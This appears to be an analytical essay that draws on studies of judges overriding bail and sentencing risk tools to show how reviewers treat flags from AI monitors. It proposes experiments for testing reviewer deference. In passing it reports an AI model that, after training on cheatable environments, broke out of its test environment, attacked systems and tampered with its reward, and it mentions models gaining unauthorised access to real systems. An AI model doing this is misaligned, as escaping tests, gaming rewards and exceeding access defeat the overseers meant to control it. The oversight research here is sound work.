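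Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depends partly on a value judgment about cash bail. Imai and colleagues found that judges who saw the PSA imposed cash bail less often, so their decisions look better the more harm one attributes to cash bail itself.

Utah's judges could read the officer's statement in a minute or two, while a transcript may run to hundreds of steps. A reviewer without time to read it all may rely more on the monitor than these judges relied on the PSA. But the reviewer can look for the flagged action in the transcript, whereas a judge cannot check a prediction when making the decision.

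### Kentucky and Virginia: effects that faded

The two trials compared cases from the same period, so they show little about how judges use a score after several years. Stevenson studied a longer period in Kentucky, comparing judges' decisions before and after a 2011 law made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly. Both changes then eroded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

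Recommendations can change judges' bail decisions more than they change who is released. If a judge follows a recommendation to drop money bail for a defendant who would have paid it, that defendant would have gone free anyway.

This kind of comparison is less reliable than a trial, because the number and type of arrests can change from year to year and the same law changed other parts of Kentucky's criminal justice system. The decline in the effect of requiring judges to consider the score is still informative, because the requirement stayed in place.

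Virginia was the first state to build a risk score into its sentencing guidelines, to pick out drug and property offenders for alternatives to prison. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) found that 46% of the offenders assessed in 2016 scored as low risk. Judges gave 42% of these low-risk offenders an alternative sentence and the rest an ordinary one. An earlier draft of the article (Garrett and Monahan, 2018) reported that judges who gave an alternative sentence typically replaced time in state prison with time in a local jail.

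Most low-risk offenders did not receive the alternative that the tool made available to them. Some of the 42% who did would have received one without the score, so that figure does not measure the score's effect. The rate varied greatly between judges and between judicial circuits.

Garrett and Monahan also surveyed Virginia's judges about the tool. Strong majorities agreed that judges should consider the risk of reoffending when they sentence eligible offenders, and reported that their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. That lack gives judges a practical reason to ignore a recommendation even if they trust the score. A sizable minority were very uncomfortable with using risk scores in sentencing. One judge reported paying "very little attention" to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Some judges were not fully aware that the tool was available, and the state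 had given them almost no training in it.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the score's effect on sentences in Virginia, which can't be inferred from the 42% figure. They found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. The effect weakened over time, as it had in Kentucky. They found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this literature and concluded that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on decisions about bail and sentencing. They argue that the decline in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias, since judges came to rely on the tool less. That is a fair description of judges, who have their own views about sentencing and plenty of other information, but it is less reassuring about people who depend on a machine's output to know where to look.

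Studies with weaker designs tend to suggest bigger effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 analysis by Viljoen and colleagues that combined 22 observational studies and found that risk assessment reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. If a court had been jailing 30% of people, that would bring the rate down to about 21%. Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias and rated the evidence weak overall. The trials measured cash bail, not incarceration, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a 9-point change would be much larger than the average change in either trial.

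### A score can also change how much people care about risk

Researchers can control more in an online experiment than in a court, but the participants are usually members of the public whose only stake is a small payment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in one such experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), people changed their predictions about defendants in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) found that people who saw the advice made more accurate predictions than people who did not, but were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone.

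Green and Chen later asked whether risk scores affect how people weigh risk as well as how they predict it. A tool that reports only risk may draw a judge's attention away from other considerations, such as the harm of jailing somebody who has not been convicted. In a 2021 experiment, members of the public made simulated decisions about pretrial release and about government loans for home improvements. In the release decisions, people who saw a risk score reacted more strongly to increases in the risk they perceived. In the loan decisions, they became more averse to risk in general and approved less aid.

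Something similar could happen with flags. Two reviewers might read the same transcript and both think there is a 20% chance that the agent did something wrong. The one who saw no flag dismisses the case because 20% seems too low to bother colleagues with, while the one who saw a flag escalates it. The flag has changed only how much suspicion seems enough to act on. A developer could detect this by asking reviewers to write down a probability as well as a decision. If the flag changes the decisions but not the probabilities, reviewers are learning nothing about the agent from it. Fear of blame could produce the same pattern.

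### Why the averages are small

The PSA influenced judges more than the raw figures suggest, partly because a recommendation can only bring a decision into line if the judge would otherwise have departed from it. In Dane County, the judge would have agreed with the PSA in about two-thirds of cases anyway, so the extra 5.6 percentage points of agreement amount to about one in six of the remaining cases. In Utah, where judges disagreed with the PSA far more often, the change was about one in ten such cases. In both places, judges still kept to their own view in most of the cases where they would have disagreed.

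The PSA also gives judges little new information. A judge who knows the defendant's age, charges and record has usually formed an impression of the risk before seeing the score. A monitor may add more, because it can scan an entire transcript and flag a step that the reviewer would have skipped. This could change the reviewer's mind far more than a summary of familiar facts would.

The design of the Dane County trial may also have contributed. The same judge handled cases with and without the PSA, and after a few hundred printouts might have been able to guess what the tool would recommend. If the judge applied those guesses to cases without the PSA, the difference between the groups would shrink even though the tool's influence had grown. Imai and colleagues assumed that this did not happen, and they present some evidence for that assumption.

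The reason the effects in Kentucky and Virginia faded is less clear. Habit is the simplest explanation. Judges also get little feedback to teach them to trust a score. They may hear about a low-risk defendant who commits a crime after release, but never about the crimes a detained high-risk defendant would have committed. The Virginia survey also suggests practical causes, such as a lack of training and of alternatives to prison. AI developers could face similar problems. Reviewers may pay close attention to a new monitor in its first month and much less in its tenth, especially if they never hear what happened to the cases they escalated.

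A small average effect can also hide a large effect on difficult cases. Suppose 80 of every 100 cases are so clear that no score would change the decision. If the score changes the decision in 5 of the other 20, the average effect is only 5 percentage points, but a quarter of the borderline decisions have changed. Dane County's results fit this pattern, since the 13-point fall in signature bonds occurred among people whose scores were just high enough for a cash bail recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found a 14-point fall in release at the threshold where the recommendation changed to detention.

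The effect on borderline cases may matter more for AI oversight than the average effect. Automated filters remove many obvious false alarms, so a reviewer's queue probably contains a larger share of hard cases than a judge's list does. If so, flags could influence reviewers considerably more than the PSA influenced the average decision in Dane County or Utah. This is only a guess based on how the pipeline works, but a developer could test it.

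### Hiding the flag from reviewers

The test would copy the design of the court trials. For each flagged transcript, a developer would randomly decide whether to tell the reviewer that the monitor flagged it, then compare how often reviewers escalate with and without that information.

If the queue contains only flagged transcripts, hiding the flag achieves nothing, because reviewers know that every case was flagged. The developer has to mix in transcripts that the monitor passed. The screen should also state when the monitor's verdict is being withheld, because reviewers would otherwise take a missing flag to mean that the monitor found nothing wrong. This notice should appear on some of the unflagged transcripts too. The judge in Dane County knew that a missing printout did not imply a low score. The developer must also remove the monitor's score and any machine-written summary, since either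 could reveal the verdict.

Withholding flags from reviewers need not be dangerous if the monitor reads transcripts after the agent has finished. A second reviewer could check each case whose flag was withheld a day or two later, with the flag restored, so the response to a real problem would be delayed only briefly. Urgent alerts could be left out of the experiment.

The number of cases required depends on the size of the effect. Suppose reviewers escalate 30% of flagged transcripts when they cannot see the flag, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 45% when they can. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false positive if there is none. That takes about 163 flagged transcripts in each group, or 326 in total. Reviewing these at Anthropic's pace of around 50 transcripts a week would take six to seven weeks. If unflagged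 transcripts made up a third of the queue, the experiment would take about ten weeks.

A smaller effect would be much harder to detect. If flags raised escalation by only 5.6 points, the figure for agreement in Dane County, the developer would need about 1,100 flagged transcripts per group and about 44 weeks, even without counting the unflagged ones. A ten-week experiment that found no significant effect would therefore rule out strong deference but not the modest kind found in courts. If two people reviewed each transcript independently, one with the flag and one without, the estimate would be more precise for the same number of transcripts because both would be judging the same facts, but the amount of reading would double.

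The developer could use the same reasoning that Ben-Michael and colleagues applied to bail to learn whether the flag improves decisions, without investigating the cases that reviewers dismiss. Suppose reviewers who see the flag escalate 73 of 163 transcripts, and investigators confirm 22 of them as real misbehaviour. Reviewers who do not see it escalate 49, and investigators confirm 20. Random assignment means both groups should contain about the same number of real cases, so showing the flag led reviewers to catch about 2 more, but it also raised needless escalations from 29 to 51. With numbers this small, the 2 extra catches could easily be due to chance.

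Ten weeks is also too short to detect whether the effect fades as it did in Kentucky and Virginia. To check, a developer could keep hiding one flag in ten after the main experiment ended. At 50 flagged cases a week, this would produce about 260 hidden cases a year, enough to confirm a 15-point effect over the whole year. Comparing the first six months with the last six would reveal only a large decline, so the developer would need several years of data, or more reviewers, to detect a gradual one.

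## Which recommendations people override

In the Dane County and Utah trials, judges who would have disagreed with the PSA mostly kept to their own view after seeing it. The overrides researchers have recorded in American courts mostly go in the same direction, and they cluster around particular charges, defendants and judges. This pattern helps explain why people override a machine and which flags reviewers are likely to dismiss.

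### New York judges and violent charges

New York City's Release Assessment predicts whether a defendant will return to court. Staff interview people in the holding cells before their first hearing, check their criminal records and calculate a score from 0 to 25, where 25 means the person is very likely to return. The judge then receives one of three recommendations: release the defendant without bail or supervision, consider all options, or do not grant unconditional release.

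*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compares the assessment tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended unconditional release for 79% of people charged with violent felonies, 77% of those charged with other felonies and 92% of those charged with misdemeanours.

| Charge | Tool recommended unconditional release, and the judge granted it | Tool recommended against it, and the judge refused it |
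|---|---|---|
| **Violent felony** | 30% | 96% |
| **Nonviolent felony** | 51% | 89% |
| **Misdemeanour** | 83% | 75% |

These figures imply that judges were stricter than the tool in about 55 of every 100 violent felony cases and more lenient in fewer than one. The tool rarely recommended against release, so judges had few chances to be more lenient, but they also took those chances far less often than their chances to be stricter.

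The 96% does not show that judges trusted the tool's stricter advice. Judges gave unconditional release to only 25% of all violent felony defendants, so a judge who ignored the tool and released that share at random would still have followed 75% of its recommendations against release. Goh and colleagues warn that they cannot tell how often judges considered the assessment, so an override in their data is any decision that differs from the recommendation.

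Even among violent felonies, judges treated charges differently, following 48% of release recommendations in assault cases but only 11% in firearm and weapons cases. They released only 39% of violent felony defendants with a perfect score of 25, although an earlier validation study had found that 96% of released people with that score attended every court date.

People charged with violent felonies are more likely than others to return to court. The tool is still harder on them, because it requires a higher score from some borderline defendants if the charge is violent. Judges who treat the charge as a sign that someone will not return are adding a second penalty to one that the attendance figures already did not justify.

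Judges also seem to count some facts twice. They were less likely to follow a release recommendation if the defendant had past warrants, recent convictions or no current address, although the score already includes all three. The RAND study *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that judges who depart from a recommendation often penalise criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool does.

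Reviewers could make the same mistake in the opposite direction. Suppose a monitor gives a transcript a high suspicion score because the agent used a colleague's password. The reviewer opens the transcript, sees the password and takes it as independent confirmation of the score, even though the score was based on it. This makes the reviewer more confident than the facts justify.

The New York judges' decisions can be defended. Under state law, judges must impose only what is needed to bring the defendant back to court, and may not set bail because someone seems dangerous. But the same law lists many factors they must consider, and amendments in 2022 extended three of them to all cases, including a history of using or possessing firearms and whether the alleged crime involved serious harm. A judge who is strict about a gun charge may accept the tool's prediction entirely but think other things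 matter too, such as those factors or public safety, which the tool is not designed to predict.

That defence does not easily explain the differences by race. The tool recommended release for almost identical shares of Black, Hispanic and white people charged with violent felonies. Judges followed that recommendation for 43% of the white defendants, 32% of the Hispanic defendants and 26% of the Black defendants. Adjusting for charges, criminal history, housing and other recorded differences reduced the gap between Black and white defendants from 17 percentage points to 9. The extra weight that judges put on records and housing probably accounts for part of the original gap, but the rest is unexplained.

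Override rates also varied by borough. In nonviolent felony cases, judges followed 72% of release recommendations in the Bronx and about 40% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Bronx judges were also more willing to override toward leniency, and gave unconditional release to half of the misdemeanour defendants who had a recommendation against it. Prosecutors' policies differ by borough and may explain some of this variation.

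New York City introduced a redesigned pretrial release assessment in late 2019. ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021) describes how the organisation used behavioural science in the redesign to encourage judges to adopt the tool. In violent felony cases, judges followed 44% of its release recommendations in early 2020, before the pandemic, and 30% in 2023.

*Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice* (Copp, Casey and colleagues, 2022) found that judges in a large county in the southeastern United States also often replaced a risk tool's recommendation with something more punitive, particularly for Black and Latino defendants. Copp and colleagues say these overrides are largely why detention did not get noticeably shorter, and release without money bail did not become noticeably more common, after the county adopted the tool. The overrides were also linked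 to more missed court dates and new arrests, but they may not have caused them. Judges may have been stricter with people who were riskier in ways the data do not record.

The Dane County judge, by contrast, was on the whole more lenient than the PSA, so a general preference for punishment cannot fully explain why judges override recommendations.

### What judges say about their overrides

Besides interviewing judges, Esthappan watched 50 hours of hearings in one of their courts. Judges often opened a session by announcing that a statistically validated assessment guided their decisions. They cited a score when it supported what they wanted to do, and otherwise said they were deciding "despite the" score and gave a brief moral assessment of the case.

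In one hearing, a defence lawyer argued for release because the defendant had a low score. The judge interrupted and ordered detention because the defendant had carried a gun with an extended magazine. The same judge told Esthappan that she also sets aside high scores, and gave the example of a 62-year-old with a long record caught with a tenth of a gram of crack.

Another judge admitted to using scores as cover for leniency. When a victim wants someone locked up, he explains that the law and the score guide his decision. Esthappan concludes that judges mainly use scores to justify punitive decisions, but these examples suggest that judges cite the score whenever it makes a difficult decision easier to defend.

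How much judges rely on a score can depend on how much time they have and how extreme the score is. One judge normally looks for the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agrees with it, but finds the score most useful when he has just run into court and has no time to read the file. Another finds very high and very low scores helpful, and middling scores much less so. If reviewers behave similarly, they will follow flags most on their busiest days and when the monitor's score is extreme.

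A developer that wants to know how often its reviewers dismiss flags should count the dismissals rather than rely on what the reviewers report. In a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues (2019), cited by Esthappan, 79% of judges said their decisions always or often agreed with the tool's recommendations. The New York records show much less agreement in felony cases, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the courts and tools differ.

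### How a recommendation moves the blame

If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the victim, the police and perhaps a newspaper will know. But if the judge jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody finds out, because the person had no chance to show it. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that lenders likewise see which loans people fail to repay, but never learn which rejected applicants would have repaid.

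The visible mistake is also easy to blame on a particular person. Judges in one of the courts Esthappan studied had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might put them in it the next day. Some of the judges also had to stand for re-election. They knew of no comparable process that would hold them responsible for needless detention.

If a judge follows a recommendation to be lenient and the defendant commits a crime, the judge can blame the legislature that wrote the policy. A recommendation to be strict makes leniency riskier for the judge, because critics can say the judge ignored a warning. Albright gives an example from Milwaukee, where the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

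In symbols, the judge in Albright's model sets money bail if

*p* × *B* > *q* × *D*

where *p* is the chance of a bad outcome after a lenient decision, *B* the blame for it, *q* the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *D* the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge is therefore strict whenever *p* exceeds *qD*/*B*. In the earlier invented example, halving the blame raises that threshold from 15% to 30%, so defendants with risks in between now go free without money bail.

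Kentucky's 2011 policy was a test of the model. It recommended release without money bail in 90% of cases, whereas judges had previously granted it in only about a third. After the policy took effect, the rate of such release for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the policy made no recommendation.

Some of the increase may have come from the predictions, because the policy also required judges to consider risk levels that some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges were already using these risk levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the cases where they were not, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

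Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Telling a judge that such a person is low risk gives the judge almost no new information, yet lenient decisions for this group also rose by about 15 points. The recommendation must have influenced judges in some way besides informing them about risk.

Blame is a plausible explanation, but judges may instead have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to accept the default than to give a reason for departing from it. Blame better explains Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's finding that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. That arrest is not evidence about the next defendant, but it reminds judges what a bad release can lead to. It could also make them overestimate the risk, so this finding is not conclusive.

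Kentucky's judges often overrode the recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* calculates that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Instead, it rose by only 4 points, from 63% to 67%. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of these defendants.

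The policy also helped white defendants more than Black defendants with the same recommendation. In the 2024 version of the paper, Albright found that lenient decisions rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Most of this gap came from differences in how individual judges responded to the policy. When Albright accounted for those differences, the gap shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

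Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, by about 4 points when their share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher. Although the recommendation was the same for everyone, it opened a racial gap that had barely existed before. Albright suggests that recommendations may give judges less political cover in racially mixed places, though the judges there may also differ in experience or in the elections they face.

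### Why reviewers may err towards dismissal

The blame mechanism makes many judges strict, but it may make reviewers of AI transcripts lenient, because their more visible mistake is escalating a false alarm. Colleagues spend hours investigating the alarm, a project may stop, and everyone involved soon learns that the flag was wrong. When a reviewer dismisses a real case, usually nobody looks at it again unless the agent's behaviour causes trouble that someone traces back to the flag.

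Dismissing a flag leaves a record, which reviewers have reason to fear mainly when the possible damage is dramatic and easy to trace, such as an agent deleting a customer's data. When the harm would be slow, spread out or hard to connect to one decision, fear of blame should make them more likely to dismiss the flag. Reviewers influenced by blame would then be too cautious about dramatic cases and too relaxed about subtle ones.

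The flag should still make reviewers more likely to escalate, much as Kentucky's recommendation made judges more lenient. A reviewer who escalates a false alarm can say that the monitor flagged it, whereas someone who raised the same concern alone would look foolish. But the flag's effect may not outweigh reviewers' reluctance to place an immediate burden on colleagues.

The flags on training environments that Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed concerned subtle harms. Accepting such a flag immediately creates work. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of those in use and returned them to use only after they were fixed.

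Dismissing a correct flag causes no such immediate problem, because training continues. The damage appears later, in the model's behaviour. Anthropic demonstrated this by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. This behaviour came from many environments, so it would be very difficult to blame any single dismissal for it.

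Anthropic suspects that imperfections in its quality control may have contributed to the incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. It has not explained why reviewers dismissed the flags, so the episode is consistent with the blame mechanism but does not confirm it. The reviewers may have wanted to spare colleagues work, but they may also have been overloaded or have misunderstood what the monitor had found.

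### When the monitor is the problem

A simpler explanation is that people dismiss flags because the flags are often wrong. If 95 of every 100 flags are false alarms, a careful reviewer will dismiss about 95 and will probably make a few mistakes among so many decisions. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also pay less attention to every flag.

Anthropic seems to partly agree with this, judging by its response to the wrong dismissals. Besides tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, it expects the people who build the environments to help make the monitors more precise.

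New York provides some evidence that a better tool would not end overrides. When comparing a released person who attended every court date with one who did not, the tool correctly rates the first as the more likely to attend in about 80% of cases. Among people whom the tool recommended for release and judges released, 90% attended every date, as did 92% of those charged with violent felonies. Judges still rejected 70% of the tool's release recommendations in violent felony cases.

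Those attendance figures cover only the people judges chose to release. The defendants they kept in jail may have been less likely to return to court, for reasons the tool missed. The differences between boroughs are harder to attribute to the tool, since the whole city uses the same one. Bronx and Brooklyn judges were still more likely than Staten Island judges to follow its release recommendations after Goh and colleagues adjusted for charges, criminal history and other recorded differences.

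For AI monitors, the two explanations call for different remedies. A developer whose monitor produces too many false alarms should improve the monitor. But if reviewers dismiss good flags to avoid trouble, a more accurate monitor would not change their incentives, so the developer has to change what happens to reviewers after each decision.

### Rules that change the pattern

A default takes effect unless the reviewer acts to change it. Kentucky's policy made leniency the default for most defendants, and lenient decisions increased. Albright cites a similar result from Hausman (2024) on US immigration detention, where release rates halved after the authorities removed release recommendations from the system. The underlying risk predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole drop.

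By default, a flagged case could stay open until someone closes it, or close automatically after a week. Under the second rule, a busy reviewer dismisses flags by not getting to them. Those dismissals would look deliberate in the company's records unless it logged automatic closures separately.

Requiring people to give reasons restrains them only if giving a reason takes some thought. Kentucky's judges had to explain why they were departing from the recommendation, but they could do so by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to a court officer over the phone. Reviewers could come to use "false positive" in the same way. A stricter rule would require them to cite a fact that somebody else can check, such as the message in which a colleague gave the agent permission to use her password.

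Requiring a short factual reason for escalations as well would keep reviewers from passing on false alarms just to avoid the paperwork.

Requiring a supervisor to sign off on dismissals could make reviewers more careful or less. Having to persuade a supervisor takes effort, which should discourage careless dismissals. But the two then share responsibility, so the reviewer may feel safer dismissing a doubtful case, and the supervisor may trust that the reviewer has read the transcript. A developer could find out which effect is stronger by requiring sign-off for a random half of proposed dismissals and comparing how many real cases are dismissed in each half.

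Garrett and Monahan describe a lawsuit over cash bail in Harris County, Texas, where judges departed from the pretrial services department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. An appeals court upheld a ruling that the county's bail system was unconstitutional because individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice. Judges could depart from a recommendation, but the procedure for making their decisions still had to meet a legal standard.

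Making people comply more often is worthwhile only if it improves results. The RAND study by Anwar and colleagues examines whether it does by comparing judges who differed greatly in how often they followed recommendations to release. About 15% of judges followed them less than 40% of the time, and 22% did so more than 70% of the time. A judge's area, age and previous occupation helped predict compliance, but everything the researchers observed about the judges explained only half of the variation.

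Judges who complied with the tool's recommendations at high rates released more than three times as many defendants as judges who complied at low rates. Reoffending rates did not differ between the two groups' defendants, and racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges complied more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the stricter judges could follow the tool more often without making the public less safe.

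The RAND study supports limiting overrides in courts where the tool recommends release and judges are too strict. It doesn't show that reviewers should accept more flags from a monitor, because more compliance in the study meant fewer people in jail, while more compliance with a monitor means more investigations, many of which could be wasted. The study also compared judges who chose to follow the tool and judges who chose not to, and a reluctant judge who was forced to follow it might do so in the wrong cases.

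Feedback could help judges without restricting their discretion. Goh and colleagues want New York to train its judges and regularly inform them how well the tool predicts attendance. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges who used the PSA, and in *The Intuitive-Override Model* they recommend a continuing exchange between judges and researchers. They argue that judges decide quickly and intuitively, and that a score can prompt them to stop and question a hunch.

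Reviewers probably need feedback even more, because their wrong dismissals are so rarely discovered. If a second person rechecked some dismissed flags and told the first reviewer the results, some of these mistakes would be found, and reviewers would have less incentive to dismiss doubtful cases.

### Counting dismissals by type of case

A developer can't tell from an overall dismissal rate whether the monitor is poor or the reviewers are reluctant. They would need to know how many of the real cases reviewers dismissed for each type of flag. The numbers in this table are invented.

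| Type of flag | Flags | Real cases among them | Flags dismissed | Real cases dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Password use, ordinary project** | 100 | 20 | 76 | 2 |
| **Password use, project near its deadline** | 100 | 20 | 88 | 10 |
| **Unusual network traffic** | 100 | 4 | 95 | 0 |

Reviewers dismissed network flags most often, but they missed no real cases, because the monitor is bad at that kind of flag. The problem was password flags on projects near a deadline, where reviewers dismissed half of the real cases, compared with a tenth on ordinary projects. The monitor was equally accurate for both, so its false alarms can't account for the difference.

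To fill in the last column, someone would have to recheck dismissed flags, or a random sample of them, without knowing what the first reviewer decided. If rechecking 300 dismissals turned up 15 real cases, the true share would probably lie between 3% and 8%. That is precise enough for an overall figure, but at Anthropic's pace of around 50 transcripts a week, the recheck would take reviewers six weeks. Separate figures for each type would take much longer.

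The developer could get an answer more quickly by planting known, realistic cases of misbehaviour in the queue, some attached to ordinary projects and others to urgent ones, and counting how many of each kind reviewers dismiss. About 20 planted cases of each kind would give the usual 80% power to detect a difference as large as the one in the table. Using the same examples for both kinds of project would also rule out the possibility that misbehaviour on urgent projects is just harder to recognise.

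If reviewers are correcting the monitor's mistakes, they should dismiss most flags of the types that are usually wrong but few real cases of any type. If they are overriding selectively, they should dismiss a larger share of real cases when escalation would cause more trouble or the harm would be slow to surface. If they are simply accepting the monitor's verdict, they should dismiss few flags of any type, including network flags, nearly all of which are false.

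The developer should also record who reviewed each flag and assign flags to reviewers at random. In Kentucky, an apparent difference in how judges treated Black and white defendants came mostly from judges responding differently to the same policy. Similarly, if one team reviewed the flags from all the urgent projects and dismissed more flags of every kind, its habits could easily be mistaken for an effect of deadlines.

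## Whether overrides are better than the machine's verdict

Counting the real cases that reviewers dismiss shows how often they are wrong, but not whether the monitor would have done better alone. A reviewer who misses six of twenty real cases helps if the monitor would have missed ten, but does harm if it would have missed two. Researchers have made this comparison between bail judges and the algorithm they were overriding. Most judges did worse than the algorithm, and a small group did better.

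### Bail judges in one city

Angelova and colleagues studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first places in the United States to adopt a pretrial risk assessment tool. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020, when the city stopped using the tool because of the pandemic.

The city's own tool scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention only for people who score 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins. The judge receives a report with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. The report also contains facts that the tool doesn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges, whether the defendant is homeless and sometimes a warning from a pretrial officer.

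Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which is held by video and lasts less than five minutes. They rarely ask the defendant anything. They work much like a reviewer with a transcript, and researchers can study most of what they know because it is on paper.

The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall. Because the tool recommended detention much less often than release, the numbers of lenient and harsh overrides were roughly equal. Unlike New York's judges, these judges were therefore not simply stricter than the tool.

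### Separating skill from leniency

The study calls it misconduct when a released defendant misses a court date or gets arrested again. A low misconduct rate doesn't show that a judge is good at telling who is risky, because a strict judge gets a low rate by releasing only the people who look safest. The following example compares two invented judges who each see 100 similar defendants.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
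|---|---|---|
| **People released** | 80 | 60 |
| **Misconduct among them** | 12 (15.0%) | 8 (13.3%) |
| **Misconduct if the algorithm had released the same number** | 10 (12.5%) | 5 (8.3%) |
| **Judge's rate minus the algorithm's** | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |

Judge B has the lower misconduct rate but is worse at judging risk. The algorithm would have prevented more misconduct while jailing the same number of people, 40 out of 100.

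The last row is the measure that Angelova and colleagues use. In symbols, it is

Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm at the judge's release rate)

where *M* is the share of released people who commit misconduct. To find the second term, imagine lining up the defendants by risk score and releasing them from the safest upwards until the algorithm has released as many as the judge did. A judge who overrides the tool only because she wants to release more people, or fewer, keeps the defendants in the tool's order and gets a Δ of zero. If she changes the order, Δ is negative when her changes improve on the tool and positive when they make things worse.

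The measure assumes that all judges have the same aim. That is reasonable in this city, because the law lets bail judges consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. A judge who jails someone because the crime was ugly is pursuing an aim the law doesn't allow. The measure would be much less useful at sentencing, where judges may weigh several aims.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

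The misconduct rate among defendants a judge released is on record. The rate under the algorithm is harder to work out, because some of the people it would have released were in jail, and nobody knows whether they would have come to court. Making assumptions about them doesn't help much, because 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm if all the jailed defendants would have behaved well, and none did if all of them would have caused trouble.

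The study avoids this problem by using the way the court assigns cases. The court runs day and night, and a defendant gets whichever judge is on duty. Judges who work the same kind of shift at about the same time therefore see roughly the same mix of risky and safe defendants.

If a judge released everyone the algorithm recommended for release, the misconduct rate among those people would be the true rate for the whole group. It would also be the rate the algorithm would have had if it had made the decisions. Few judges release everyone in this group, but many come close. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate in the group against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

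The line ends at a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the people recommended for release. A similar line for all defendants ends at 14.7%, which is also the rate a judge would get by releasing people at random, since a random selection is on average as risky as the whole group. Repeating the calculation for other cut-off scores gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate found among the judges.

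### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), or about 15%, higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Following the algorithm would have prevented about 300 incidents of misconduct a year without jailing any more people.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. The standard error for that estimate is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges.

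Among the people the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, more than the 14.7% expected if the judges had released everybody. Releasing everybody would still have raised the number of incidents, from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free. If both percentages are right, the people the judges jailed would have committed misconduct less often than those they released. By a rough calculation, their rate would have been about 9%.

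This could be true. If judges jail people for serious charges, and those people are more likely than others to come to court, as they are in New York, judges will jail many people who would have behaved. But the 14.7% is an extrapolation, and its margin of error includes a rate of about 20% among the people in jail. So the claim that most judges did worse than chance is less certain than the claim that most did worse than the algorithm.

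The comparison with the algorithm holds up in many checks. In one, the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption most favourable to the judges about everyone beyond that point. At least 87% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm.

Caring more about serious crimes than about missed court dates doesn't seem to explain the weaker judges' results. When the researchers weighted each incident by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges fell short of the tool, and counting only violent arrests gave a similar picture. Giving up some accuracy to treat racial groups more equally doesn't seem to explain the results either. About a third of the judges did produce smaller racial gaps than the tool, but these tended to be the more accurate judges. The researchers also built a more sophisticated algorithm from the same facts, and 95% of judges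 fell short of it.

Luck doesn't explain the differences between judges either, because a judge who looked one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases was, on average, 0.7 points worse in the second half. When Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, they still estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

The study compares judges who had the algorithm's advice with the algorithm alone, so it doesn't show whether those judges would have done better or worse without the advice.

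### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into two groups to find out what distinguished the better ones. The stronger group beat the algorithm by 1.5 percentage points on average, and the weaker group trailed it by 3.5. They put judges in the weaker group only if there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the algorithm, so the stronger group probably includes some who also did worse. The findings below therefore compare more skilled judges with less skilled ones and don't describe only the top 10%.

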